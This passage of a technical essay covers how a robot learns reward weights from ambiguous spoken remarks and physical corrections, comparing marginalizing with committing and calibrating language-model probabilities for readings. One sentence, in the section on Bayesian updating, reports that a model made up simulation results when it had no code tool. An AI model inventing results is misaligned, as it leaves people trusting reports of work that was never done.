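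Committing still gives the better estimate more often than not. When the user meant the laptop, the committed learner's expected error is 1.50, against 1.82 for the marginalizing learner. When the user meant the vase, the committed learner's expected error is 3.50, against 2.22. A builder who tests both learners on only a few remarks could easily conclude that committing is better, because the test may not include one of the occasional bad misgroundings that reverse the result.

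Committing looks worse when there are more than two readings. It changes the estimate for only one feature, from 0 to 1, when the best estimate for that feature is p, so it improves on ignoring the remark only if p is above 0.5. If the leading reading has probability 40% and three others have 20% each, ignoring the remark is better than committing, and marginalizing is better than both.

All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose the learner assigns the laptop probability q when the true probability is p. Marginalizing then has an extra error of 2(q − p)², and committing amounts to setting q = 1. If the learner assigns 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, marginalizing adds 0.18, still less than the 0.32 from committing. But if it assigns 0.6 when the truth is 0.95, marginalizing adds 0.245, against 0.005 from committing. Marginalizing with badly underconfident probabilities can therefore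 be worse than committing to one reading.

### From weights to paths

An error in the weights harms the user only if it changes what the arm does. The earlier paths A and B have distances from the laptop and the vase of (3, 1) and (1, 3). With weights of (0.6, 0.4), A scores 2.2 and B scores 1.8. With (1, 0), A scores 3 and B scores 1. Both learners choose A, so if these are the only paths, committing to one reading does the user no harm.

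If we add path C, which stays 2.5 units from the laptop and 2 from the vase, the committed learner still chooses A, by 3 to 2.5. The marginalizing learner chooses C, whose expected reward is 2.3, compared with 2.2 for A. C earns half a unit less than A if the user meant the laptop and one unit more if the user meant the vase. The marginalizing learner switches to A once the laptop's probability passes two-thirds.

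For the next movement, marginalizing is worthwhile when the most likely reading has a probability below roughly 80%, the remark is forceful, and a compromise path exists. Above 90%, the arm will nearly always take the same path with or without marginalizing. The exception is a remark about something where a mistake would be very serious, since the extra error grows with the square of the shift.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, its expected value is the same sum with each weight replaced by its mean. A risk-neutral planner, which maximizes expected reward, therefore needs only the mean weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers a designer's true goals from an imperfect reward function, points out that planning this way ignores all the uncertainty the learner represented.

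The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* draws sample weights from the posterior and chooses the path whose worst result across the samples is best. The negative covariance between the two objects' weights matters for such a planner. A path that keeps the same distance from both objects has the same expected reward whichever one the user meant, but a planner that uses only the two separate variances cannot identify this path as safer. Risk aversion also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things along with bad ones, and its choices depend on an arbitrary decision about which behaviour counts as zero reward.

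The decision to ask a question also needs the separate readings, because an answer is valuable only if it could change the path.

### A later remark reinterprets an earlier one

The arm moves on, and the user adds, "You can go right up to the vase." This remark is unambiguous and acts as a measurement of −1 on the vase's weight, again with noise variance 1.

The two readings of the first remark predict different scores for the second. If "that" meant the laptop, the learner has heard nothing about the vase and expects a score from N(0, 2), which has density 0.220 at −1. If "that" meant the vase, the vase's weight is N(1, 0.5) and the learner expects a score from N(1, 1.5), which has density only 0.086 at −1. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.220 = 0.132 for the laptop and 0.4 × 0.086 = 0.034 for the vase, so the probability of the laptop reading rises from 0.60 to about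 0.79. This makes sense because a person who had just told the robot to keep away from the vase would be unlikely to then say that it could go right up to it.

Under the laptop reading the mean weights are now (1, −0.5), and under the vase reading they are (0, 0.33). Their weighted average is (0.79, −0.33). The laptop's weight has risen from 0.60 to 0.79, although the user did not mention the laptop.

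A learner that had committed to the vase ends with weights of (0, 0.33), because it averages the prior at 0 with the scores of 2 and −1, all equally reliable. The arm will keep a little away from the vase, although the user has just said it needn't, and will not avoid the laptop at all.

The size of the revision depends on how the builder scores permission. "You can go right up to the vase" may express indifference rather than a wish for closeness. If so, it should score 0, and the probability of the laptop reading rises only to 0.64.

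The same arithmetic shows how much committing to a guess reinforces it. Suppose the user had instead repeated "Keep away from that", with the wording and scene again favouring the laptop 60 to 40. A learner that had committed to the laptop would now predict strong words about it, and would assign a 77% probability to the second "that" meaning the laptop. A learner that kept both readings would assign 64%. The extra 13 points come from the first learner's own guess, not from anything the user did.

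This problem is familiar in aircraft and satellite tracking, where a radar return may belong to any of several targets. One family of methods keeps several possible histories and drops the unlikely ones later. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) calls this a "delayed decision philosophy", since later data can settle earlier assignments. Gammelli and colleagues report that deferring decisions even briefly can help considerably in crowded scenes.

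### Why scaling the update is not enough

One shortcut is to skip the mixture and multiply each reading's update by its probability. The laptop's weight moves by 0.6 × 1 and the vase's by 0.4 × 1, which gives (0.6, 0.4). This is the exact mean, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means.

If the learner also scales the drop in variance, it gets variances of 0.70 and 0.80 instead of 0.94 and 1.04. It is overconfident because it omits the 0.24 that comes from disagreement between the readings. It also loses the covariance between the two weights, so when the user says that the arm can go right up to the vase, the vase's weight falls but the laptop's stays at 0.60. If the user later explains, "I meant the laptop," a learner with the full mixture can drop the vase reading and arrive at (1, 0), but one that scaled its update has no record that the 0.4 on the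 vase came from the same remark.

Abi Nader and colleagues use a more refined form of scaling, updating each feature's weight separately by an amount that depends on the language model's attention and confidence scores. This is fast enough to use while someone is steering, but separate updates cannot represent that the remark was about either one object or the other.

Keeping the covariance removes most of the error. The learner replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean, variances and covariance, a technique called moment matching. Minka (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derives a one-line formula for a measurement that may be irrelevant clutter. The mean moves by the scaled amount, and the variance gets an extra term for the chance that the update was wrong. With the desk's numbers, his formula also gives 0.94 and 1.04. The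 table shows each learner's mean weights after each remark.

| Learner | After "Keep away from that" | After "You can go right up to the vase" |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.79, −0.33) |
| Single Gaussian with covariance | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.76, −0.31) |
| Scaled update | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, −0.22) |
| Committed to the laptop | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −0.50) |
| Committed to the vase | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.33) |

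Two other shortcuts look like marginalizing but get even the mean wrong. One divides the noise variance by the probabilities, treating the remark as 0.6 of a measurement of the laptop's weight and 0.4 of a measurement of the vase's. This gives a mean of (0.75, 0.57), with variances of 0.63 and 0.71. The other puts the probabilities into the feature vector, as if the user had expressed a view on a blend of 60% laptop and 40% vase, and gives a mean of (0.79, 0.53). Both raise the two weights together by more than the remark justifies. A developer whose language model scores each feature between zero and one could make the second mistake without noticing.

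The fractional measurement resembles variational methods, which approximate the posterior by treating the readings and the weights as independent. Hjort and Titterington (2026), in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*, show that in a class of simple mixtures the posteriors from these methods become as narrow as they would be if we knew which component each data point came from. In the same problems, moment matching reached the correct variance as the data accumulated, but the paper covers only problems with a single unknown.

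### How the number of readings grows

After one remark with two possible readings, the exact posterior is a mixture of two Gaussians. After two such remarks it has four components, because each reading of the first can go with each reading of the second. n remarks with K readings each produce Kⁿ components, so ten remarks with three readings each give 59,049.

By summing over each remark's groundings separately, as described earlier, the learner needs only 30 terms to find the probability of one candidate set of weights. To get the mean weights, however, it must either multiply out the product into all 59,049 Gaussians or evaluate the 30 terms at many candidate weights. The second option is easy with two weights, since a 100 by 100 grid needs only 300,000 terms. With the six features of the driving task in Abi Nader and colleagues' work, an equally fine grid would have a trillion points.

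In practice the growth is often slower, because only ambiguous remarks multiply the components. If the user names the object in seven of the ten remarks, the mixture has 27 components. A household robot that hears a few vague remarks a day could probably keep the exact mixture for a while. Eventually it must simplify the mixture, as *A Bayesian Filtering Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) does after every step, and the methods for this differ in what they discard.

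### Pruning and merging

Pruning removes the least likely components and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. It discards whole readings, which the learner cannot recover however well they fit later remarks. Committing is the extreme case, where the learner prunes to one component after every remark. Pruning a component at 1% is much safer than pruning the vase at 40%, but a long history can have thousands of components at 1% or less that matter together. A learner can reduce the damage by waiting for a few more remarks before pruning.

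Merging uses moment matching to replace several components with one Gaussian. This keeps their mean and covariance but loses the record of which remark changed which weight. After merging, the learner can still use "You can go right up to the vase" to raise the laptop's weight, but it can no longer make full use of "I meant the laptop."

*Adaptive mixture approximation for target tracking in clutter* (2022) notes that merging tends to spread the uncertainty out, whereas pruning leaves each remaining component only as uncertain as its own update made it. For a robot carrying coffee, overestimating uncertainty seems better than underestimating it.

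Merging loses more when the readings are further apart. In the desk example, the two means, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are close compared with the uncertainty around them, so a single Gaussian is a reasonable summary. If the user had shouted and the score had been 8, the means would be (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the merged Gaussian would be centred on (2.4, 1.6), which is unlikely under either reading. A sensible compromise is to merge only similar components. *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) does this pair by pair, starting with the pair whose merger distorts the distribution least, until the mixture is small enough.

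Merging after each remark also makes the result depend on the order of the remarks. If the user had first said that the arm could go right up to the vase, and then "Keep away from that", the single Gaussian would have the exact means, (0.79, −0.33), instead of (0.76, −0.31). Minka's expectation propagation reduces this dependence by revisiting the data, typically four or five times. The learner removes its approximate summary of a remark, recomputes the probabilities of the readings from the other evidence, and summarizes the remark again. In the desk example, revisiting "Keep away from that" once gives the exact mean and covariance, because it is the only ambiguous remark.

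Much of the software for robots that build maps while moving accepts only ordinary Gaussian measurements. Nguyen, Turton and Meyer (2026), in *Moment-Matching Probabilistic Data Association for Optimization-Based SLAM*, merge the possible matches and then construct a "virtual measurement" that would have produced the same result. In preliminary simulations with missed and false detections, this could improve localization compared with choosing one match. But the method would fail for "Keep away from that", because it requires that the update never increase uncertainty in any direction, and the vase's variance rose from 1 to 1.04. Reward-learning software that expects one clean measurement per remark would have the same problem.

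### Particles and importance sampling

A particle method represents the belief as a large set of guesses, each a complete set of weights, with more credit for guesses that fit the remarks. It does not need the belief to have any particular shape, and it never lists the combinations of readings. It discards every possibility that no particle represents. The learner usually copies the good particles and deletes the poor ones, and after many rounds nearly all the survivors may descend from a few early guesses. If those guesses put the laptop first, few of the remaining particles will fit later evidence for the vase, so that evidence will have little effect.

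Recent systems apply the idea to language. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (2025) updates particles from sentences, which requires the probability of the sentence under each particle, the same quantity the speaker model provides. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a language model proposes many possible user goals, and each distinct goal becomes a particle weighted by how often it came up. The procedure tends to drop goals that came up only once, so an unusual but correct reading can disappear before the user gives more evidence. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses hypotheses written as text as its particles and has a language model rewrite duplicates so that the set does not collapse onto one hypothesis.

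Importance sampling is simpler. The learner draws many reward weights from a starting distribution, often the prior, and gives each more influence the better it explains all the remarks. Lin and colleagues use this method for their flight-booking model and take the posterior mean as their estimate of the user's preferences. It keeps every reading, but most samples contribute little once the evidence is strong. In the desk example, 1,000 samples from the prior are equivalent to about 600 independent samples from the posterior after "Keep away from that". After ten clear remarks about the laptop, each with a score of 2, they are equivalent to about 74. With five features and ten such remarks about each, a million samples would be equivalent to only about two.

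Minka compared sampling with methods that fit a single Gaussian on his clutter problem. The Gaussian methods improved substantially with more data because the true posterior became more Gaussian, which the sampling methods could not take advantage of. But on a small dataset whose posterior had three separate peaks, every Gaussian method settled on one peak and sampling did better. An early conversation with a new user resembles the second case, since the user has made few remarks and there are several incompatible ways to read them.

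For a desk robot with a handful of features, a reasonable design is to sample only the groundings. Each particle then holds one reading of every ambiguous remark, along with the exact Gaussian over the weights given those readings. The robot should also keep the remarks, which take up almost no memory, so it can redo the calculation if the user corrects it.

### A committing learner in full

Sumers and colleagues built a shape-collecting learner that handles real chat messages and commits to one reading of each. It works in stages, and each stage passes a single answer to the next.

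A logistic regression on single words and pairs of words assigns a type to each piece of a message. It was trained on 685 utterances that the researchers labelled by hand. The type determines where the learner looks for the relevant features. For praise or criticism, it counts the features of the objects the robot has just collected. For a statement of the right action, it searches for the name of a corner, such as "top left", and counts the features of the objects there. For a description, it searches for the names of colours and shapes using a list of synonyms, which treats "magenta" and "violet" as pink.

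An off-the-shelf program for analysing social media posts scores the sentiment from −1 to 1, and the learner multiplies this score by 30. "I think Yellow is bad" gets −16 after this scaling. The learner then scales the feature vector so that its entries add up to one, and runs the Bayesian regression with a noise variance of 0.5.

With that noise variance, the learner gives each remark almost full weight. "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a score of 13. With the prior variance of 25, the estimate for blue squares rises from 0 to 12.7, above the highest value of any object, 10, and its variance falls from 25 to 0.49. If the learner had attached the remark to the wrong feature, a clear contrary remark with a score of −13 would only bring the estimate back to zero.

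Under the error formula, committing to a feature with a 90% chance of being right, when there is one alternative, adds 2 × 12.7² × 0.1², or about 3.2, to the expected squared error. Even after allowing for the larger scale of the weights in the game, this is more than six times the increase on the desk. The noise variance was tuned for the whole system, so a learner that averaged over readings might do best with a different value.

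The approach suited the game, where the features were colours and shapes that are easy to name. It would suit the desk less well. "Keep away from that" names no feature on a list, so word matching could not attach the score to anything.

A logistic regression gives a probability for each type of feedback, but the learner uses only the most likely type. It could marginalize with little extra work by running the update for all three types and averaging the results. The word lists are harder to adapt because they give no probabilities. The language models in newer systems can use the scene to work out what "that" might be, but they generally return a single feature mask. Hwang and colleagues also penalize the learned reward during training if it depends on anything outside the mask.

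## Getting probabilities for the readings from a language model

The calculations so far assumed that the learner knows "that" has a 60% chance of meaning the laptop. In practice the learner would probably get this probability from a language model, given a written description of the desk, the arm's path and the conversation. The model's estimate may be badly wrong. If it is 95% when the right probability is 60%, marginalizing has an extra error of 0.245, compared with 0.32 for committing to the laptop, so marginalizing keeps only about a quarter of its advantage.

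Suppose there are two readings and the language model gives the leading one probability q. Committing to that reading is better than marginalizing over both only if its true probability is above (1 + q)/2, which is 97.5% when q is 95%. Marginalizing with an overconfident model is therefore nearly pointless, but rarely harmful.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A language model can supply the probability of a reading given the remark, p(g | u, x), or the probability of the remark given a reading, p(u | g, x). The joint model multiplies p(u | g, x) by the prior probability of each reading.

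Suppose the user has worried about electronics before, so the laptop has a 75% chance of being the topic before anyone speaks. The vase is closer to the cup, so a user who means the vase says "that" 60% of the time, and a user who means the laptop says it 30% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 for the laptop and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for the vase, which become 60% and 40% when rescaled to sum to 1.

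If the builder puts the user's history in the prompt and asks which object the user meant, a perfect model returns 60% for the laptop and 40% for the other object. These probabilities already include the prior. A builder who mistakes them for p(u | g, x) multiplies them by the prior, 75% and 25%, a second time and gets 0.45 against 0.10, or 82% for the laptop. Counting the prior twice adds 0.095 to the expected error. Treating the likelihoods 0.3 and 0.6 as probabilities of the readings is the opposite mistake, because it leaves the prior out. It gives the laptop only 33% and adds 0.14 to the expected error.

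The builder can divide out the prior. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives 0.8 for the laptop, and dividing 0.4 by 0.25 gives 1.6 for the vase, so the words fit the vase twice as well. The learner needs only this ratio, which it can combine with its own p(g | w, x) for each candidate set of weights.

This works only if the builder knows which prior the language model used. The builder could estimate it by running the same prompt without the remark and asking what the user is likely to comment on. *BASIL* (2025), which measures how far models shift towards a user's opinion, elicits the prior, likelihood and posterior separately, then compares the stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives. The same check on the desk would show whether dividing by the stated prior makes sense. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, avoids the problem by taking only likelihoods from the language model and applying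 an explicit prior once. It also groups evidence from a common source, which would help with remarks that are not independent.

### Asking which reading the user meant

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The builder can list the readings as A for the laptop, B for the vase, C for both, D for the arm's last movement and E for something else, and ask the model to answer with one letter. The learner then takes the probabilities of the five letters and rescales them to sum to one. This requires only one short call to the model.

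Labelling the readings with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities works better than comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), token probabilities look well calibrated in multiple-choice tasks but differ substantially from accuracy in free-form answers. Scoring a sentence also requires combining the probabilities of its tokens. In *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) found that multiplying them gave every reading a very low score, so they scored each reading by its least probable token.

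Token probabilities also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text in front of each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction.

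These probabilities aren't available to users of most leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Where a builder can get them, they depend on the particular chain of reasoning the model wrote. If that chain ends with "so the user means the laptop", the letter A will get nearly all the probability, even if earlier steps raised doubts.

The learner can ask the model the same question N times and use the share of each answer as its probability. This works with any model but takes N calls. Sampling noise adds 2p(1 − p)/N to the expected error, where p is the model's chance of giving a particular answer. At p = 60%, that is 0.048 for ten calls and 0.016 for thirty, so ten calls would be enough if the counts were unbiased.

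If a language model is asked repeatedly for the most likely reading, the frequencies of its answers usually aren't its probabilities for the readings. A model that correctly judges the laptop to be 60% likely should name the laptop every time, so ten calls would give it a frequency of 100%. Asking for one plausible reading, drawn in proportion to its probability, avoids this in principle, but it relies on the model to randomize well.

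Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025), in *SIL*, instead use sampling to decide when a robot should ask for clarification. Their system samples several interpretations of a command at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is) and measures how much they differ in meaning. A large spread, combined with signs such as hedged wording, makes the robot ask. The system completed 90.4% of tasks with its uncertainty estimates and 62.8% without them. However, the spread depends on the temperatures the builder chose, and it doesn't give the probability of each reading.

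*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model choose between pairs of candidate goals, and turns each goal's wins and losses into a probability. If the model chooses the laptop over the vase in all eight comparisons, the laptop's score is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. The score estimates how often the laptop wins a comparison, so a laptop that the model favors only 60–40 can still score 90% if the model chooses it every time.

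**Stated confidence.** The builder can ask the model to write a percentage for each reading. This takes one call and needs no special access, but the numbers tend to be extreme. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday situations where one new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely. When asked for a single probability, the models often answered at the very ends of the scale. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of these answers in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, the averaged estimates also responded less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. The dataset records only whether the new sentence should make each conclusion more or less likely, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme numbers were more accurate.

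Stated percentages also fall on a few round values. If token probabilities are available, the learner can average over the digits the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the first digit after "0.", using the midpoint of the range each digit covers. If the model has a 60% chance of writing 9 and a 40% chance of writing 5, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, while the written answer alone would suggest 0.9 or more. In tests on four datasets, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that a similar average over two digits was slightly better than stated confidence, and clearly better than ordinary token probabilities, at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

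The builder should ask about all the readings at once. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked for their confidence in it, and the models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Probabilities from separate conversations may also be inconsistent with each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. The probabilities had to satisfy basic rules, such as summing to one across all outcomes. For almost every model and rule, answers from separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

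Numbers are safer than words such as "probably". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models take probability words to mean higher probabilities than people do.

### Scoring the remark under each reading

A language model can also estimate p(u | g, x) directly. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2024) prompts a model to role-play a person with a given goal, then computes how probable the user's words would be as that person's next line by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens. The learner repeats this for each goal and applies Bayes' rule. On the desk, the prompts would describe someone worried about the laptop, someone worried about the vase, and so on. The method needs one scoring pass per reading and a model that gives probabilities for text it did not write, which in practice means an open model.

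Ma and colleagues tested the scoring on multiple-choice questions with five options, each of which they rephrased in four ways to make 20 candidate goals. The highest-scoring candidate came from the right option 94.4% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 88.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version. This was a fairly easy test of ranking, because the words being scored were the original wording of the right option. It gives no evidence that a score of 60% is right 60% of the time. In simulated shopping and household tasks, their full system beat a version without the scoring, but human raters saw no significant improvement over a system that just gave the transcript to a language model.

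Small differences in token probability between readings multiply over a remark. If each of ten tokens is 1.3 times as probable under one reading as under the other, the whole remark is about 14 times as probable, even if the differences reflect only style. "Keep away from that" raises another problem. A model playing someone worried about a laptop may nearly always generate the word "laptop". "That" would then be improbable under every reading, and the learner would be relying on a ratio of two small, unreliable numbers.

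*AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring people's beliefs and goals, has the language model judge only whether the utterance is likely or unlikely given the goal. But "Keep away from that" is likely whether the user means the laptop or the vase, so these judgments would hardly distinguish the two readings.

There is also some evidence that language models are worse at judging the likelihood, meaning the probability of the user's words given a reading. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, used language models inside theories of how people interpret each other. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternative meanings and phrasings, but they were better at intuitive judgements than at theoretical ones. "Which object did the user mean?" is a more intuitive question than "How often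 would someone who meant the vase use exactly these words?" Asking for the probability of each reading and dividing out the prior may therefore work better than asking for the likelihood directly.

### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

If language models updated correctly by themselves, a builder could have them infer the reward weights as well as the readings. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models update correctly in two settings. The first was 20 Questions with 40 target animals. In the second, a model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt included all the relevant probabilities so that the researchers could compute the exact posterior.

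Without intermediate reasoning, all five models failed in both settings. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian learner did. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior on the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner's performance. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell to nearly zero.

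So the arithmetic of updating is no longer much of an obstacle for a reasoning model with a code tool. But the protein task supplied every likelihood, and in 20 Questions the researchers computed the ideal answer from the model's own likelihoods, so neither task tests whether a model can judge how strongly "that" suggests the vase.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn reward weights from choices. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The paper compares two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, one trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other trained on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the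 model without this training was close to chance (one in three).

Training on the best guess given the evidence therefore worked better than training on the correct answer. For the desk, this suggests training a model on the spread of readings people give a remark, so that it isn't rewarded for guessing what one speaker meant. Even the better model's token probabilities were more decisive than the Bayesian assistant's, so a builder would still need to correct them.

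### Extreme probabilities on ambiguous sentences

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues demonstrated this overconfidence in 2023. They tested language models of up to 16 billion parameters on sentences such as "The boy saw the man with the telescope", each with two formal translations. For three of five types of ambiguity, the models tended to put extreme probability on one translation. People's choices were much less one-sided, and the three annotators disagreed on the meaning of 38 of 80 sentences.

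Newer, far more capable models still tend to give extreme probabilities. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, how likely everyday conclusions were, such as that an accident had made traffic worse. They sampled each answer 30 times and compared the results with ratings from 25 to 30 people. The models rarely gave values in the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 was the least extreme, and their repeated answers almost never varied as much as people's did. This task concerns what will probably happen, not what a speaker meant, but Jhang found the same crowding at the ends of the scale in still newer models, and a vague remark calls for a middle value.

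The 2023 experiments also suggest a simple remedy. When the prompt contained ten similar sentences with translations of both kinds, the probabilities followed the mix in the prompt fairly closely. A desk robot's prompt could therefore include the user's earlier vague remarks and what the user turned out to mean by each.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

To check calibration, the builder needs remarks paired with what the speaker meant. People can watch the arm move, comment freely, and say after each comment what they were referring to. The builder then groups the remarks by the probability that the model gave to its leading reading, and counts how often that reading was right. Here is an invented example with 200 remarks and two readings each:

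| Average probability of the leading reading | Remarks | Leading reading correct | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30 | 57% | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 66% | 0.60 |
| 0.96 | 120 | 70% | 0.71 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability and the success rate, weighted by the number of remarks in each group. It is about 0.20 here, mostly because of the bottom row.

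Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities by dividing the log-odds of each one by a single number, T. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The builder picks the T that makes the speakers' actual meanings most probable, about 3.5 for this table. With this T, the calibration error falls to about 0.03, and a model output of 95% becomes 70%. For the ambiguous "that", the extra error from marginalizing falls from 0.245 to 0.02.

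The calibration check has to use ambiguous remarks. Suppose a model assigns 95% to its leading reading of every remark, and the test set has 90 clear remarks, on which it is right 99% of the time, and 10 ambiguous ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. It is right 95% of the time overall, so its calibration looks perfect. But the learner still loses the full 0.245 on every ambiguous remark. Using a separate T for remarks that name no object would fix this.

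Temperature scaling also can't change which reading is most probable. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 mini put nearly all its probability on one state when an independent reference favoured another. In such cases the builder needs a correction that learns which readings the model confuses, for instance that it answers "laptop" for many remarks about the vase. The paper fits such a correction on separate labelled data, which improves the result but doesn't make it perfect. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly calibrates against a reference distribution over the possible meanings rather than a single correct label, which suits remarks that people interpret differently.

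A correction applies to one model, one prompt and one way of getting the probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Corrections also transfer imperfectly to new situations. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, extra training cut the calibration error of one confidence measure from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. A system calibrated on desk tasks will therefore probably have larger errors on kitchen tasks.

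### Masked IRL, a system without reading probabilities

Hwang and colleagues' Masked IRL uses a language model for grounding but keeps no probability over readings. It describes the scene with 19 numbers for the position and orientation of the arm and the positions of a table, a laptop and a person. GPT-4o turns the instruction into a feature mask over these numbers. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks the positions of the arm and the laptop. If the instruction is vague, GPT-5 first rewrites it using the demonstration.

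With clear instructions, 79% of the numbers the masks marked were relevant, and the masks missed no relevant numbers. With vague instructions, only 53% were relevant. Rewriting the vague instructions raised this to 71%, but the masks then missed 12% of the relevant numbers. The learner has no way to distinguish doubtful masks from certain ones, whereas Abi Nader and colleagues at least ask for a confidence score. If GPT-5 returns two possible rewrites, each becomes a full training example, so the learner treats the alternatives as if both were correct.

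The training penalty limits the damage because it only discourages the learned reward from changing when random noise is added to the numbers marked zero. A version that deleted those numbers instead performed poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

This penalty would be easy to adapt because it is proportional to one minus the mask entry. Replacing each entry with the probability that the number matters gives exactly the average penalty over all the masks. If the probabilities were 60% for the laptop and 40% for the vase, the reward would incur 40% of the full penalty for depending on the laptop's position and 60% for depending on the vase's. Like the scaled update, the averaged mask would still lose the fact that the user meant one object or the other. Hwang and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding explicit uncertainty estimates to the masks.

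## Using physical corrections and later remarks to settle the reference

Even a well-calibrated language model may assign a 60% probability to "that" meaning the laptop and 40% to the vase. But users usually also push the robot's arm as they speak, point at something, or complain again a minute later, which gives further evidence about what they meant.

### A push and a remark together

Suppose the arm is moving between the laptop and the vase. The user says "Keep away from that" and pushes the arm one unit farther from the laptop, which also brings it one unit closer to the vase. The user could have pushed the other way. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the probability of the push depends on the laptop's reward weight minus the vase's.

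After the remark, the mean weights are 1 for the laptop and 0 for the vase if "that" meant the laptop, and the reverse if it meant the vase. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the weights, a user who meant the laptop would push away from it about 75% of the time, and a user who meant the vase would do so about 25% of the time. A push away from the laptop therefore gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for the laptop and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for the vase, which raises the probability of the laptop from 60% to 82%. A push in the other direction would have lowered it to about 33%.

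The remark also changes what the learner should infer from the push. With no remark, the push raises the mean of the laptop's weight by about 0.5 and lowers the vase's by the same amount, because the user may have wanted more distance from the laptop or less from the vase. If the user has already said "Keep away from the laptop," the learner already partly predicts the push, so the vase's mean falls by only about 0.3.

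The combination fails when two features always change together. Suppose the laptop and the vase stand side by side, so that any push away from one is an equal push away from the other. The probability of the push then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and that sum has the same distribution, N(1, 1.5), whichever object the user meant. The probabilities of the two readings therefore stay at 60% and 40%, however often the user pushes.

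The ambiguity is harmless on this desk because every path that avoids the laptop also avoids the vase. It starts to matter when somebody moves the vase. The learner can then use the next push to tell the two features apart, provided it has kept both readings until then. Otherwise, it needs the user to name the object.

### How QuickLAP combines the two

QuickLAP handles a physical correction and a remark made at the same time. Abi Nader and colleagues built it at MIT and published it at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026. It recovered people's reward weights more accurately than learning from the corrections alone, in simulation and in user studies.

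The robot plans the path that is best under its current weights, and the user then steers or pushes it onto another path. For each feature, QuickLAP computes the change Δ, which is the total along the new path minus the total along the old one. If the user pushes the arm away from both objects, Δ might be 0.5 for the laptop and 0.4 for the vase. An older method that ignores the user's words would multiply each Δ by the prior variance and add the result to the weight.

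QuickLAP next sends the remark and the list of changes to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, which returns the feature mask. The prompt includes a warning that a feature can be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. For example, a driver who swerves around a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and the mask is meant to stop the car from learning that the driver dislikes the centre of the lane.

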